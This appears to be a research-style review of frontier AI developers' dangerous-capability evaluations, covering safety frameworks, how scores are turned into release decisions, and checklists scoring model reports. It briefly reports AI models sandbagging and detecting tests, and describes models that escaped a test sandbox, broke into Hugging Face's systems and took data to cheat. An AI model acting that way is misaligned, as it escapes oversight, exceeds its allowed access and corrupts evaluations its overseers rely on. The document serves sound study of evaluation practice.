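# How reliable AI developers' dangerous-capability evaluations have been: the published record

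## What developers test for and how they reason from the results

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as guiding a biological attack or breaking into well-protected computer systems. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release, and often during training. They publish the results and use them to argue for releasing a model, either as it is or only with extra safeguards.

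*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that also tests models, compares twelve developers' policies. The most common concerns are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. In biology and chemistry, developers worry that a model could help someone with some scientific training make a weapon that would otherwise require a specialist. The tests range from exam questions to trials with people. According to METR, Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet examined how much more novices could do with the model than without it (called uplift), whether the model could automate work on acquiring a pathogen, and how accurate it was on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology research problems.

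Cyber tests measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The concern about AI research is more indirect, because a model that could replace a developer's research staff might speed up progress so much that every other danger arrived early. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives this as one reason for testing AI research ability. Some developers also test for autonomy in a narrower sense, meaning a model's ability to copy itself across servers, run its own deployment and earn the money to keep going. Developers' policies differ in the risks they cover. In late 2025 Meta's policy covered only cyber, chemical and biological risks, while Google DeepMind's also covered the manipulation of people and misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

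### A short history of the documents

OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 was an early model report, a document about a model's tests and risks that the developer publishes with the model. Companies call these documents system cards or model cards. OpenAI had asked outside specialists to test whether GPT-4 could help with weapons, and the team that later became METR had tested whether it could copy itself and gather resources. No published policy yet tied such findings to a decision.

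Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes it as the first safety framework, meaning a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it does when they appear. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the original logic as a set of if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a certain level of ability, called the capability threshold, the company would bring in a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic defined the first two sets, ASL-2 and ASL-3, in detail and left the later ones largely undefined.

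OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve in existence. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these frameworks. Companies keep revising them. Anthropic's reached version 3.4 in July 2026, its ninth version in under three years. A month later, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was redrafting its Preparedness Framework.

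The newest kind of document is the risk report, a longer text in which a developer argues that the risk from its models is at a stated level. Anthropic regards a May 2025 report on its safeguards as the prototype. Its *2025 pilot risk report* followed, based largely on evidence up to August of that year, and METR could read the passages redacted from the public version. Since February 2026 Anthropic has been committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months. A model report mostly describes what one model can do, while Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as a whole, including those it runs only internally, and discusses safeguards as well as abilities. The *Risk Report* ends with a verdict on each of four threats, including "very low" risk for automated research and low risk, with substantial uncertainty, for novel chemical and biological weapons. The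 second report appeared on 14 August 2026 and ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

### From a score to a release

Suppose a model correctly answers 40% of a set of questions on laboratory work, and human specialists correctly answer 60% (their score is the expert baseline). To conclude that it may release the model, the developer must infer the model's ability from its score, infer from that ability that the model is below a threshold, and decide that a model below the threshold may be released.

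*Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the developers' trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, defines an evaluation as a structured test and an assessment as the whole procedure of running several evaluations and analysing what they mean for risk. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the philosophical reason for separating the test from the reasoning. Drawing on a long literature about educational and psychological testing, it argues that validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a score rather than to the test itself. For example, a score of 40% might be good evidence that a model is weaker than its predecessor but poor evidence that no novice could build a weapon with its help.

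**Score to ability.** The 40% score reflects the model's ability only if it is close to the best the model can do, and low scores can have other causes. The model may have refused some questions because its developer trained it to, and the testers may have counted those refusals as lack of knowledge. It may also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Frontier Model Forum says developers should check for both. Or the testers may not have tried hard enough to get the model's best performance, an effort called elicitation. Better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training can change a result a good deal. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) includes an October 2024 admission that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason in writing before it answers or taking the best of several attempts. Seven of the twelve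 frameworks that METR compared contained a commitment on elicitation.

Other errors push the score up. If the test questions leaked into the training data, the model will look more able than it is. This matters less for a rule-out argument, which infers that a model lacks a dangerous capability because it scored below a stated level, since the model's real ability is even lower than its score suggests. But leaked questions can invalidate a comparison between two models. So can saturation, which occurs when models score so high on a test that it no longer distinguishes between them.

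Scores can mislead in further ways when the models tested are agents, which act through software over many steps. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a cap on how much text a model may process during a task. If the aim is to find out what the model can do, the cap may hide ability. If the aim is only to describe one set-up, the score is fair, but somebody with a larger budget may get more out of the same model. A score that records only success or failure also misses what the agent did on the way. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno recounts how OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment during a cyber test in July 2026, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and took information that helped them cheat. The break-in was much better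 evidence of what the models could do than the final score on that test, which would have been worth very little.

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Anthropic acknowledges that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. Repeating a test does not fix this problem, nor does it fix a badly chosen set of questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, about AI benchmarks in general, that a test can give the same score every time and still leave out much of the ability it is meant to measure.

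**Ability to threshold.** Even if the 40% fairly measures what the model knows about laboratory work, it does not establish whether the model has reached a threshold. The developers' thresholds concern how much a model could help people cause harm, and none is defined as a test score. Anthropic's concerns whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI asks whether a novice gets meaningful help towards a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks whether actors with low to medium resources could cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The thresholds also do not share a baseline.

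Frontier Model Forum describes three ways across the gap, and every one of them needs a premise that the test itself does not supply:

- A relative assessment shows that the new model scores lower than an older one that the developer released safely. It inherits any mistake in the judgement on the older model, and it is no help with a model that is stronger than everything before it.
- A bottleneck assessment picks out a skill that experts think an attacker would lack, such as hands-on laboratory technique, and shows that the model cannot supply it. If the experts have picked the wrong skill, the result means little.
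- A threat simulation has people carry out a stand-in for a large part of the attack, with and without the model. This is the most direct evidence of the three. It is slow and costly, the stand-in has to resemble the real thing, and a trial with too few people can miss a real effect.

Musheno defines an impressive skill as a dangerous capability when it weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm, and which constraints remain depends on the attacker. A novice with an excellent written protocol still lacks materials and hands-on experience, while a state laboratory has both and may lack only the idea. So a model with the same score could be harmless when used by a novice and dangerous when used by a state laboratory.

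Anthropic has conceded that this step is the hard one. By February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and has responded with precautionary classification, which means treating a model as over a threshold because the tests cannot show that it is under it. It is no easier to tell from a test whether a model has reached the company's threshold for AI research. Anthropic would consider that threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed and automation plausibly accounted for much of the doubling. Also in February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was not over the research threshold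 then in force, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and rested on more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic now says that it cannot specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

**Threshold to release.** A model below the threshold may be released with ordinary safeguards, but one above it needs more. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model rated "High" needs strong safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them even during development. OpenAI first rated a model Critical in September 2026, in *Path to Astra*. The company had concluded that Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could still release Astra if the safeguards were good enough,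 but judging that takes a different set of tests, which have their own failures.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, follow older risk-management standards in separating the analysis of a risk (how likely, how bad) from the decision whether it is acceptable. No evaluation can settle that decision, because it depends on how much danger is tolerable and for what benefit. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one designated officer make the final decision. If their case relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models impose much of the risk anyway, the board and an oversight trust must also approve it. A release on those grounds could comply with the policy even if the overall danger from AI were high, so approval for release does not imply that a model is safe. Developers can also decide against a model for reasons other than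 a threshold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release, and says the company has held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

### What a "below threshold" result is worth

Many of the weaknesses in the first two steps reduce a test's sensitivity, the share of dangerous models it would catch. A small calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on sensitivity. The arithmetic is the same as for a medical test.

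Imagine 1,000 models, of which 200 are over the threshold, so that before any testing the chance for a given model is 20%. The test raises a false alarm on 10% of the 800 harmless ones and clears the other 720. If it catches 90% of the dangerous models, it misses 20. A cleared model is then one of 740, and the chance that it is over the threshold is 20 in 740, or about 3%. If the test catches only half of the dangerous models, it misses 100, and the chance is 100 in 820, about 12%. In general, with *p* for the prior chance, *s* for the sensitivity and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the chance that a cleared model is over the threshold is

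*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

| Dangerous models caught | Chance after a clear result, prior 20% | Chance after a clear result, prior 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 10% |
| 50% | 12% | 36% |
| 10% | 20% | 50% |

In the bottom row, the test flags dangerous models no more often than harmless ones, so a clear result doesn't change the probability that a model is dangerous. The right-hand column matters because models improve. As they come closer to a threshold, the prior rises, and a clear result is much less reassuring than the same result from the same test two years earlier. The false-alarm rate has little effect. With a prior of 20%, tripling the rate to 30% leaves the 3% figure at about 3% and raises the 12% figure to 15%.

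A second test helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. If two tests each catch half of the dangerous models, independently of one another, the 12% falls to about 7%. If both miss the same models, for example because the same weak prompting lowered the scores on both, the figure stays at around 12%, and adding more tests with the same flaw doesn't reduce it.

Nobody knows the sensitivity, *s*, of these tests. Doctors measure a test's sensitivity on patients who are known to have the disease, but developers watching for the first model to cross a threshold have no confirmed cases to try the test on. They, and anyone who wants to check them, have to argue for its sensitivity indirectly, from the quality of the elicitation and the realism of the tasks.

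### Four questions about a track record

Each past claim of safety raises four questions: whether the developer reported the test, whether the test was sound, whether the conclusion followed from it, and whether the conclusion proved true. The answer can be yes to some and no to others, as in the case of Anthropic's admission of October 2024. The company reported the gaps in its elicitation, first in an internal document and then publicly. By its own account, some of the tests were not fully sound. It concluded that the shortfalls posed minimal risk, which follows only if better elicitation would not have raised the scores by much. Anthropic said it believed the danger of a serious underestimate was low, but gave no measurement to support this. The conclusion may well have been true anyway, because a model far below a threshold will score low on almost any test.

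A developer can therefore be right on poor evidence. In the calculation above, with a prior of 20%, the test that catches half of the dangerous models is still right in 720 of its 820 clearances, or 88%. Even the useless test in the bottom row is right for 80% of the models it clears, because most of the models were harmless. A developer could build up a long run of correct verdicts this way, and the run would be better evidence that the models were harmless than that the tests were good. A developer who relied on the good test would also be wrong about the 20 dangerous models it clears, despite having done nothing badly.

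The last of the four questions is the hardest to answer. A threshold describes what a model would enable someone to do, and the absence of an attack may mean only that the safeguards held or that nobody capable tried. Developers do revise their own verdicts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report downgraded the safety verdict the company had given itself in February. But each risk report covers the models of its own date, and Anthropic had stronger ones by the summer, so the downgrade alone does not show that the February verdict was a mistake. That would require evidence that the February models were riskier than Anthropic had judged.

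## How much the published reports disclose

Nobody knows how sensitive these tests are, so outsiders have to judge a test by how the developer ran it. Most can learn this only from the model report. Several groups of researchers have used checklists to record what these reports include and omit.

### The STREAM standard

STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is a checklist for reporting dangerous-capability evaluations. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues drew it up in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its eight authors include staff of GovAI, METR and SecureBio, which builds biology tests for AI models. Version 1 covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. It does not cover trials with people or open-ended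 probing by experts.

One paper argues that model reports look like scientific papers but often lack the information scientists need to check the work. It cites companies in other industries that vouched for their own products with flawed or selective evidence. Merck, for example, obscured data on the heart risks of its drug Vioxx for five years. Medicine's CONSORT guidelines, which list what researchers should report about a clinical trial, are a model for fixing the problem.

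STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | What a report should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat that the test bears on, the scores that would rule a capability in or out, a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and scoring | 9 | The number and type of questions, who or what graded the answers, how well the graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the techniques for getting the model's best performance |
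| Performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, the uncertainty and number of runs, results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Who the human experts were and how they scored, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and its link to the results, what would have changed it, forecasts, time allowed for interpretation before release, disagreements |

At most 23 of the 28 criteria apply to any one test, because some depend on whether the graders are human or automatic and others on whether there is a human baseline. A report partly meets a criterion if it contains a stated minimum of information, and fully meets it if it also contains most or all of a longer list. A developer may withhold details that would help an attacker and still get credit if an independent third party has seen them and vouches for them.

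### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three had helped to write the standard. The companies had published their reports before it existed, so they could not have written them to fit it. The sample was favourable. The researchers took one report per company from among the most detailed available, because some other developers had published nothing on their flagship models or too little to compare.

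For most of the tests, two analysts applied the criteria separately and wrote down their reasons. The Gemini report had only one analyst at this stage, for lack of time. All three researchers then met to review every judgement and settled disagreements by consensus or, in a few cases, by majority vote. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalizing the scores. They warn that a reasonable person applying the same criteria could disagree with some of the scores.

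For each criterion, Reed and colleagues took the best performance by any test in any of the three reports. On this composite, the companies met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, and eight of those fully. No report met any of the other seven. Single tests generally fell far short of the composite:

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 (55%) |
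| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Selected LAB-Bench questions (the report's highest count) | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology test and weapons-knowledge test (the report's highest count) | 5 of 19 (26%) |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used some version of the same virology test, but only Google printed labelled confidence intervals for it, and only OpenAI and Anthropic printed the scores of human experts. Secrecy is a poor explanation for gaps like these, because a competitor had already published the same kind of detail about the same test. Some of the gaps would be very easy to fill, since a developer could copy the number of questions or the expert score from the paper that introduced the benchmark.

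The seven criteria that nobody met are a harder problem. They include a sample question, full details of elicitation, and the conditions that would falsify the developer's conclusion. The missing elicitation details matter most for judging sensitivity. Most reports include some basic information about elicitation, but without the prompts, tools and number of attempts, a reader cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or poor elicitation. Reed and colleagues understand why a company might withhold the details, since they could help attackers or be worth money to competitors. They suggest showing everything to an independent party, who could then confirm publicly that the testers followed good practice.

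Falsification conditions are the results that would have led the developer to a different verdict, especially a higher risk rating. OpenAI had "indicative thresholds" of this kind but used them internally. Anthropic published a threshold for each test but not how the thresholds would combine into a decision. Readers of either report therefore could not work out which scores, if any, would have changed the company's verdict. Reed and colleagues would accept a provisional list of conditions, published in advance, that the developer is free to revise. They don't ask for binding rules, and they accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole.

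### What readers could not see

Three cases show how much a single omission can matter.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores only with those of other Gemini models. Readers could see that the new model did somewhat better than the old ones on each test, but not whether any of the models was good enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from published studies. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model, because the experts took a harder version of that test. But expert performance is a natural threshold for ruling out dangerous capabilities, and readers could not tell from Google's report that the model was near or above it on all six tests.

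The second case concerns the same test, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a format in which the model picks one correct answer from several. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggests that the newer model was no better at this work. SecureBio later ran both models in its recommended format, which requires the model to pick every correct answer and no others. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. If a developer had used the tie to argue that o3 was no more dangerous than an older, safely released model, the argument would have depended on the test format.

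Reed and colleagues suggest that the models may have saturated the easier format. However, OpenAI had also used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions, so the format was not the only thing that changed. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI had not ignored a known standard. OpenAI disclosed which format it had used but did not explain how the choice could affect the scores, although the same report clearly explained a similar change to ProtocolQA, from multiple choice to open-ended.

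Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 includes results on 33 private questions about biological weapons. It describes the questions only as testing knowledge of such weapons and of "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". Readers cannot tell from this whether the model had to recall facts or to reason and plan, or whether a vague summary would have earned full marks. The number of questions does let them estimate the uncertainty in a score. If the 33 are a random draw from all the questions one might ask on the subject, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 17 points either way. But readers would need to see an example question to judge how hard the test is and how it relates to building a weapon. Reed and colleagues point out that OpenAI published redacted examples from a biology study in 2024, and that releasing a single question carries much less risk of contaminating future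 training data than releasing the whole set.

### A longer view

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored a larger and more mixed group of documents, 20 evaluation reports from October 2023 to February 2025. Developers wrote thirteen of them, and outside testers such as METR and the British government's AI Security Institute wrote the other seven. The checklist has nine items, mostly about the circumstances of an evaluation. A report got 2 points for covering an item comprehensively, 1 for covering it minimally and 0 for leaving it out.

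The average score was 0.86. Reports scored highest on their own limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluation covered (1.25). They scored lowest on integrity (0.15), meaning how the testers were selected and who paid them. The next lowest score was for access and resources (0.35), meaning what kind of access the testers had to the model and how much time, money and computing power they had. Most reports therefore gave readers little help in judging whether the testers were independent or had the means to find anything. Outside testers' reports averaged about 0.98, only a little higher than the 0.80 for the developers' own.

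Documents from one company can differ as much in how much they disclose as documents from different companies. Google's paper on Gemini 1.5 got the highest score of all 20 (1.44), while its report on Gemma 2, a smaller model, got 0.56. A few months later, Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro disclosed the least of the three that Reed and colleagues examined. The two checklists cover different things, so these results don't prove that Google became more secretive. Still, the variation is a reason not to treat one report's score as a lasting fact about the company.

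### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more companies and considers much more than their reports. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The Summer 2026 edition, its fourth, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, which range from current harms to whistleblower protection. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts, six academics and the founder of an advocacy group, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew well. They could weigh the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

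The risk assessment domain has six indicators. Three concern a company's own work: whether it tests for dangerous capabilities, how clearly it explains its elicitation, and whether it runs trials with people. The other three concern the role of outsiders: whether anyone independent of the company reviews its evaluations, whether outsiders test the model before release, and whether the company pays people who report flaws.

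| Company | Model | Risk assessment grade | Tests of dangerous capabilities that the institute found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | C+ | Biology and chemistry, cyber, AI research, misalignment, manipulation |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | C+ | Biology and chemistry, cyber, AI research, misalignment |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | C+ | Biology and chemistry, cyber, AI research, misalignment, manipulation |
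| Meta | Muse Spark | D+ | Biology and chemistry, cyber, AI research, misalignment |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | D- | Biology and chemistry, cyber, deception and manipulation |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | F | No details, apart from a cyber score given for another purpose |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen 3.5 Max | F | None |
| DeepSeek | V4 | F | None |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | F | None |

These grades mix what a company does with what it reveals. The institute concedes that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and that because companies control what they disclose, it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. A company that tested thoroughly but published nothing would look the same as one that did not test. The letter grades are also imprecise. The institute gives OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 as a C in its table and as a C+ in its text.

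The institute also campaigns for outside control of the AI industry. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. One of the 37 indicators records whether a company has endorsed that statement, and another records whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Both belong to the information-sharing domain, so they did not affect the grades above. But the institute chooses the panel, the indicators and the evidence the panel sees, and low grades help its campaign.

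The grading sheets, however, are public and mostly cite page numbers in the companies' own documents, so anyone can check the right-hand column without trusting the institute. Staufer and colleagues, using a different checklist, also ranked Mistral and one of DeepSeek's reports at the bottom of their list. The evidence on what each company publishes is therefore more reliable than the distinction between a C+ and a B.

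Other scorecards cover related topics. SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates companies' safety frameworks, and the institute uses SaferAI's indicators for that domain. Stanford researchers scored AI companies' general transparency in 2023 and 2024. Zach Stein-Perlman runs two websites closer to the subject, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, but according to the institute he last updated them in September 2025.

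### Companies that publish little or nothing

Five of the nine companies got a D- or an F for risk assessment, for different reasons. xAI published a report on Grok 4.1, but it was thin, and one panellist wrote of "gaping holes". In it, xAI gave scores on biology, chemistry and cyber tests, with some comparisons with people and other models, and disclosed that it had tested a version without safeguards. The report contains nothing on AI research, and xAI did not assign the model a risk level.

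Z.ai's report on GLM-5 includes a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real software. Anthropic used CyberGym to help assess the cyber risk of Claude Opus 4.7. Z.ai presented its score as a measure of performance and drew no conclusion about danger, so readers learn something about the model but have no safety claim from the company that they could check.

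The Future of Life Institute found no dangerous-capability evaluations for the models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. This does not show that the models are dangerous or that nobody tested them. The absence would be some evidence of danger if the companies published good results and withheld bad ones. But a company that routinely omits such tests is not obviously hiding anything about one model, so the omission does not change the chance that the model is over a threshold.

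The institute notes that Chinese developers have to file security assessments with regulators before release, which may partly explain why they make fewer voluntary commitments and disclosures. However, no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses the risks that dangerous-capability evaluations test for, so the filings may not include such tests either. None of this applies to Mistral, which is French.

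DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral also let anyone download the weights of many of their models, the numbers that make a model work. McCaslin and colleagues consider public reporting especially important for these releases because the developer often cannot take them back. But the studies of reporting quality mostly cover companies that don't release their weights. Reed and colleagues' finding that developers had at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria concerns three of the developers most open about their testing.

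### Has disclosure improved?

Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports had become more detailed over time, but they did not measure this, and their counts stop in spring 2025. The Future of Life Institute's notes on the 2026 reports allow a rough comparison with the gaps Reed and colleagues found.

Disclosure of elicitation methods looks better. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI disclosed that it ran each hacking challenge in a set 16 times and estimated how often at least one of 12 attempts would succeed. It also described the tools the model could use. Anthropic reported using agent software with specialised biology tools, and testing versions of the model trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. Meta reported the number of attempts per task in several fields, including up to 100 tries at submitting an answer in one cyber test. However, the institute recorded which techniques each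 company mentioned, not whether the descriptions were full enough to satisfy STREAM.

According to the institute, OpenAI had set numerical thresholds in advance for the laboratory and design tests most relevant to its "Critical" level for biology, and GPT-5.5 scored below them. This comes closer to a statement of what would have changed the verdict than anything Reed and colleagues found in the three 2025 reports.

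Google has moved much of its detail into a separate document. The model report on Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to a longer safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier model. Together, the two reports seem to contain far more than the Gemini 2.5 Pro report did, including a comparison of expert-designed attack scenarios with what a person could find on the web. But readers have to work out which results still apply to the newer model. The institute's reviewers rated Google slightly behind Anthropic and OpenAI on the detail of its model reports.

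Information about the testers remains scarce. The institute surveyed companies about financial and other ties to their outside evaluators. It found that Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of them, and that the other companies disclosed little about how independent their evaluators were or how freely they could publish. Staufer and colleagues had found that reports up to early 2025 scored lowest in this area.

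California's SB 53, and similar laws in New York and Illinois, now require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments by the time they deploy a new frontier model. The summaries must cover the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer could probably comply and still leave out most of what STREAM calls for, since a summary need not include a sample question, an expert baseline or the number of attempts.

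The leading companies generally seem to disclose more about their methods than they did in spring 2025, and Meta now publishes a long report. The evidence for this is weaker than the counts for 2025, because the institute's staff listed what they found rather than scoring each test against fixed criteria. For the companies at the other end of the table, there is little to compare.

### Completeness and rigour

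All these checklists measure how well a developer documents a test. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM addresses the quality of reporting, not the quality of the underlying evaluations. Under the scoring rules in *Audit Cards*, a developer gets full marks for the item on review if it reports that nobody reviewed an evaluation and justifies this. Similarly, a developer could meet every criterion in STREAM by describing in perfect detail a test that misses most dangerous models, while another could score poorly because it ran an excellent test but published only two sentences about it.

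Completeness scores can also depend on where the graders look. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built an automated system that gathers published results on AI benchmarks of all kinds, about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the cases they checked, at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test was missing, such as the limit on answer length. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider had reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. The outsiders had supplied 16.6% of these settings on average, and the developers none. Missing settings matter because testers who choose different ones can get different scores. For GPT-5, three organisations reported scores between 84.7% and 98.9% on the same set of mathematics problems.

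Another of their figures may understate how much benchmark makers disclose. The median benchmark in their collection had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for, but their system could match only 211 of the 635 benchmarks to a card describing the benchmark. Among the benchmarks on which GPT-5 has results, those with a card had 93% of the documentation and the rest had 11%. The low median may therefore be due more to cards that nobody had yet generated than to information the benchmark makers left out.

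Reuel and colleagues consider "safetywashing" the larger danger, meaning that developers may treat a high completeness score as evidence that an evaluation was good, when it shows only that the documentation was adequate. Partly for this reason, they give no letter grades and set no pass mark. They admit that they cannot fully prevent people from misreading the scores this way.

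## Whether the reported results support the conclusions

A developer can document a test fully, run it well and still draw a conclusion that the score does not support. To check for this, a reader has to compare each safety claim with the evidence for it and ask what else would have to be true for the claim to follow.

Until about the middle of 2025, most of these claims were rule-out arguments. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises that such arguments often rest on. The first is that a model that doesn't show a capability in testing probably can't cause harm with it. The second is that testers will see precursors, or weaker forms of a dangerous ability, before the ability itself appears. Both premises make low scores reassuring, but they give no reason to call a model safe when it scores as well as human specialists. If the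 precursor premise is right, a score that high may be a warning that the dangerous ability will follow.

### Six claims from spring 2025

Stein-Perlman's short, openly critical review, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), compared the conclusions OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic drew about biology and cyber with their published results. His main complaint is that the companies don't explain why their results indicate safety when the models often seem to have done well on the tests of dangerous capabilities.

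| Developer and field | Conclusion | Results offered, as Stein-Perlman reports them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | o3 is "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, but not there yet | Four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting: one close to saturation, the other three at or well above the expert baseline |
| Google DeepMind, biology | Gemini 2.5 Pro does not yet "consistently or completely" help with the key bottleneck stages | Six multiple-choice tests without human scores, and a mention of open-ended probing |
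| Anthropic, biology | Claude Sonnet 4 is below the threshold for stricter safeguards, but Claude Opus 4 may not be | Many scores, with thresholds that Anthropic mostly does not explain |
| OpenAI, cyber | Models cannot "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges, or get through realistic simulated networks without the solution code | 70% on the professional challenges for Deep Research, a web research agent |
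| Google DeepMind, cyber | Models lack dangerous capabilities | Low scores, without a stated threshold |
| Anthropic, cyber | Claude Opus 4 lacks dangerous capabilities | Two of four network challenges solved, and "generally higher performance" than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three simulated networks |

OpenAI's claim about biology has the widest gap between results and conclusion. o3 equalled or clearly beat the experts on three of the four tests, yet OpenAI concluded that the model could not yet give a novice meaningful help. That conclusion needs a further premise, for example that novices fail because they lack hands-on skills that none of the four tests measures. Such a premise may well be true, but according to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI did not explain how it got from the scores to its conclusion, or which results would have changed that conclusion.

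A result is evidence of safety only if harmless models produce it more often than dangerous ones. In odds, the rule is

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if the model is over the threshold ÷ chance if it is under).

If the prior chance that a model is over the threshold is 20% (odds of 1 to 4), and a model over the threshold is twice as likely to match the experts as one under it, then an expert-level score raises the odds to 2 to 4, a chance of 33%. If the test is so easy that both kinds of model always match the experts, the chance stays at 20%, so the score isn't evidence that the model is safer in either case.

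o3's results do not show that it was dangerous. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) points out that a result can be valid without supporting a broader claim. Batalis is a biochemist who writes with CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. In one of her examples, a model can find errors that testers have added to published laboratory protocols, but this is not direct evidence that it can help someone work out why a real experiment failed. Stein-Perlman writes that o3's results "seem to suggest" dangerous capabilities, which goes further than tests of this kind allow. The scores do support his weaker claim that they don't rule such capabilities out.

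A developer could use Batalis's point to argue in its own defence that the tests are much easier than the real task, so even an excellent score is compatible with safety. It would then have to name a score, or a result on some other test, that would be incompatible with safety, because a test cannot help to rule anything out if every possible score on it is compatible with safety.

It is hard to name the score at which a capability becomes dangerous. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, a researcher describes trying to set a threshold for a group of tests that included persuasion and hacking. The team did not know how much expertise a real attacker would have to overcome, or which part of an attack would be hard. Combining several abilities into one threshold "became really a big mess", and the team felt unable to defend the result.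 After months of work, it switched to a new set of four evaluations, which the researcher did not think fully solved the problem.

Because Google gave no human scores, Stein-Perlman could not tell whether the company believed Gemini 2.5 Pro was weaker than a human expert, or safe even if it was stronger. The model was near or above expert level on all six tests, so Google can't have based its conclusion on those scores alone. It must have relied heavily on the open-ended probing, for which it published no results.

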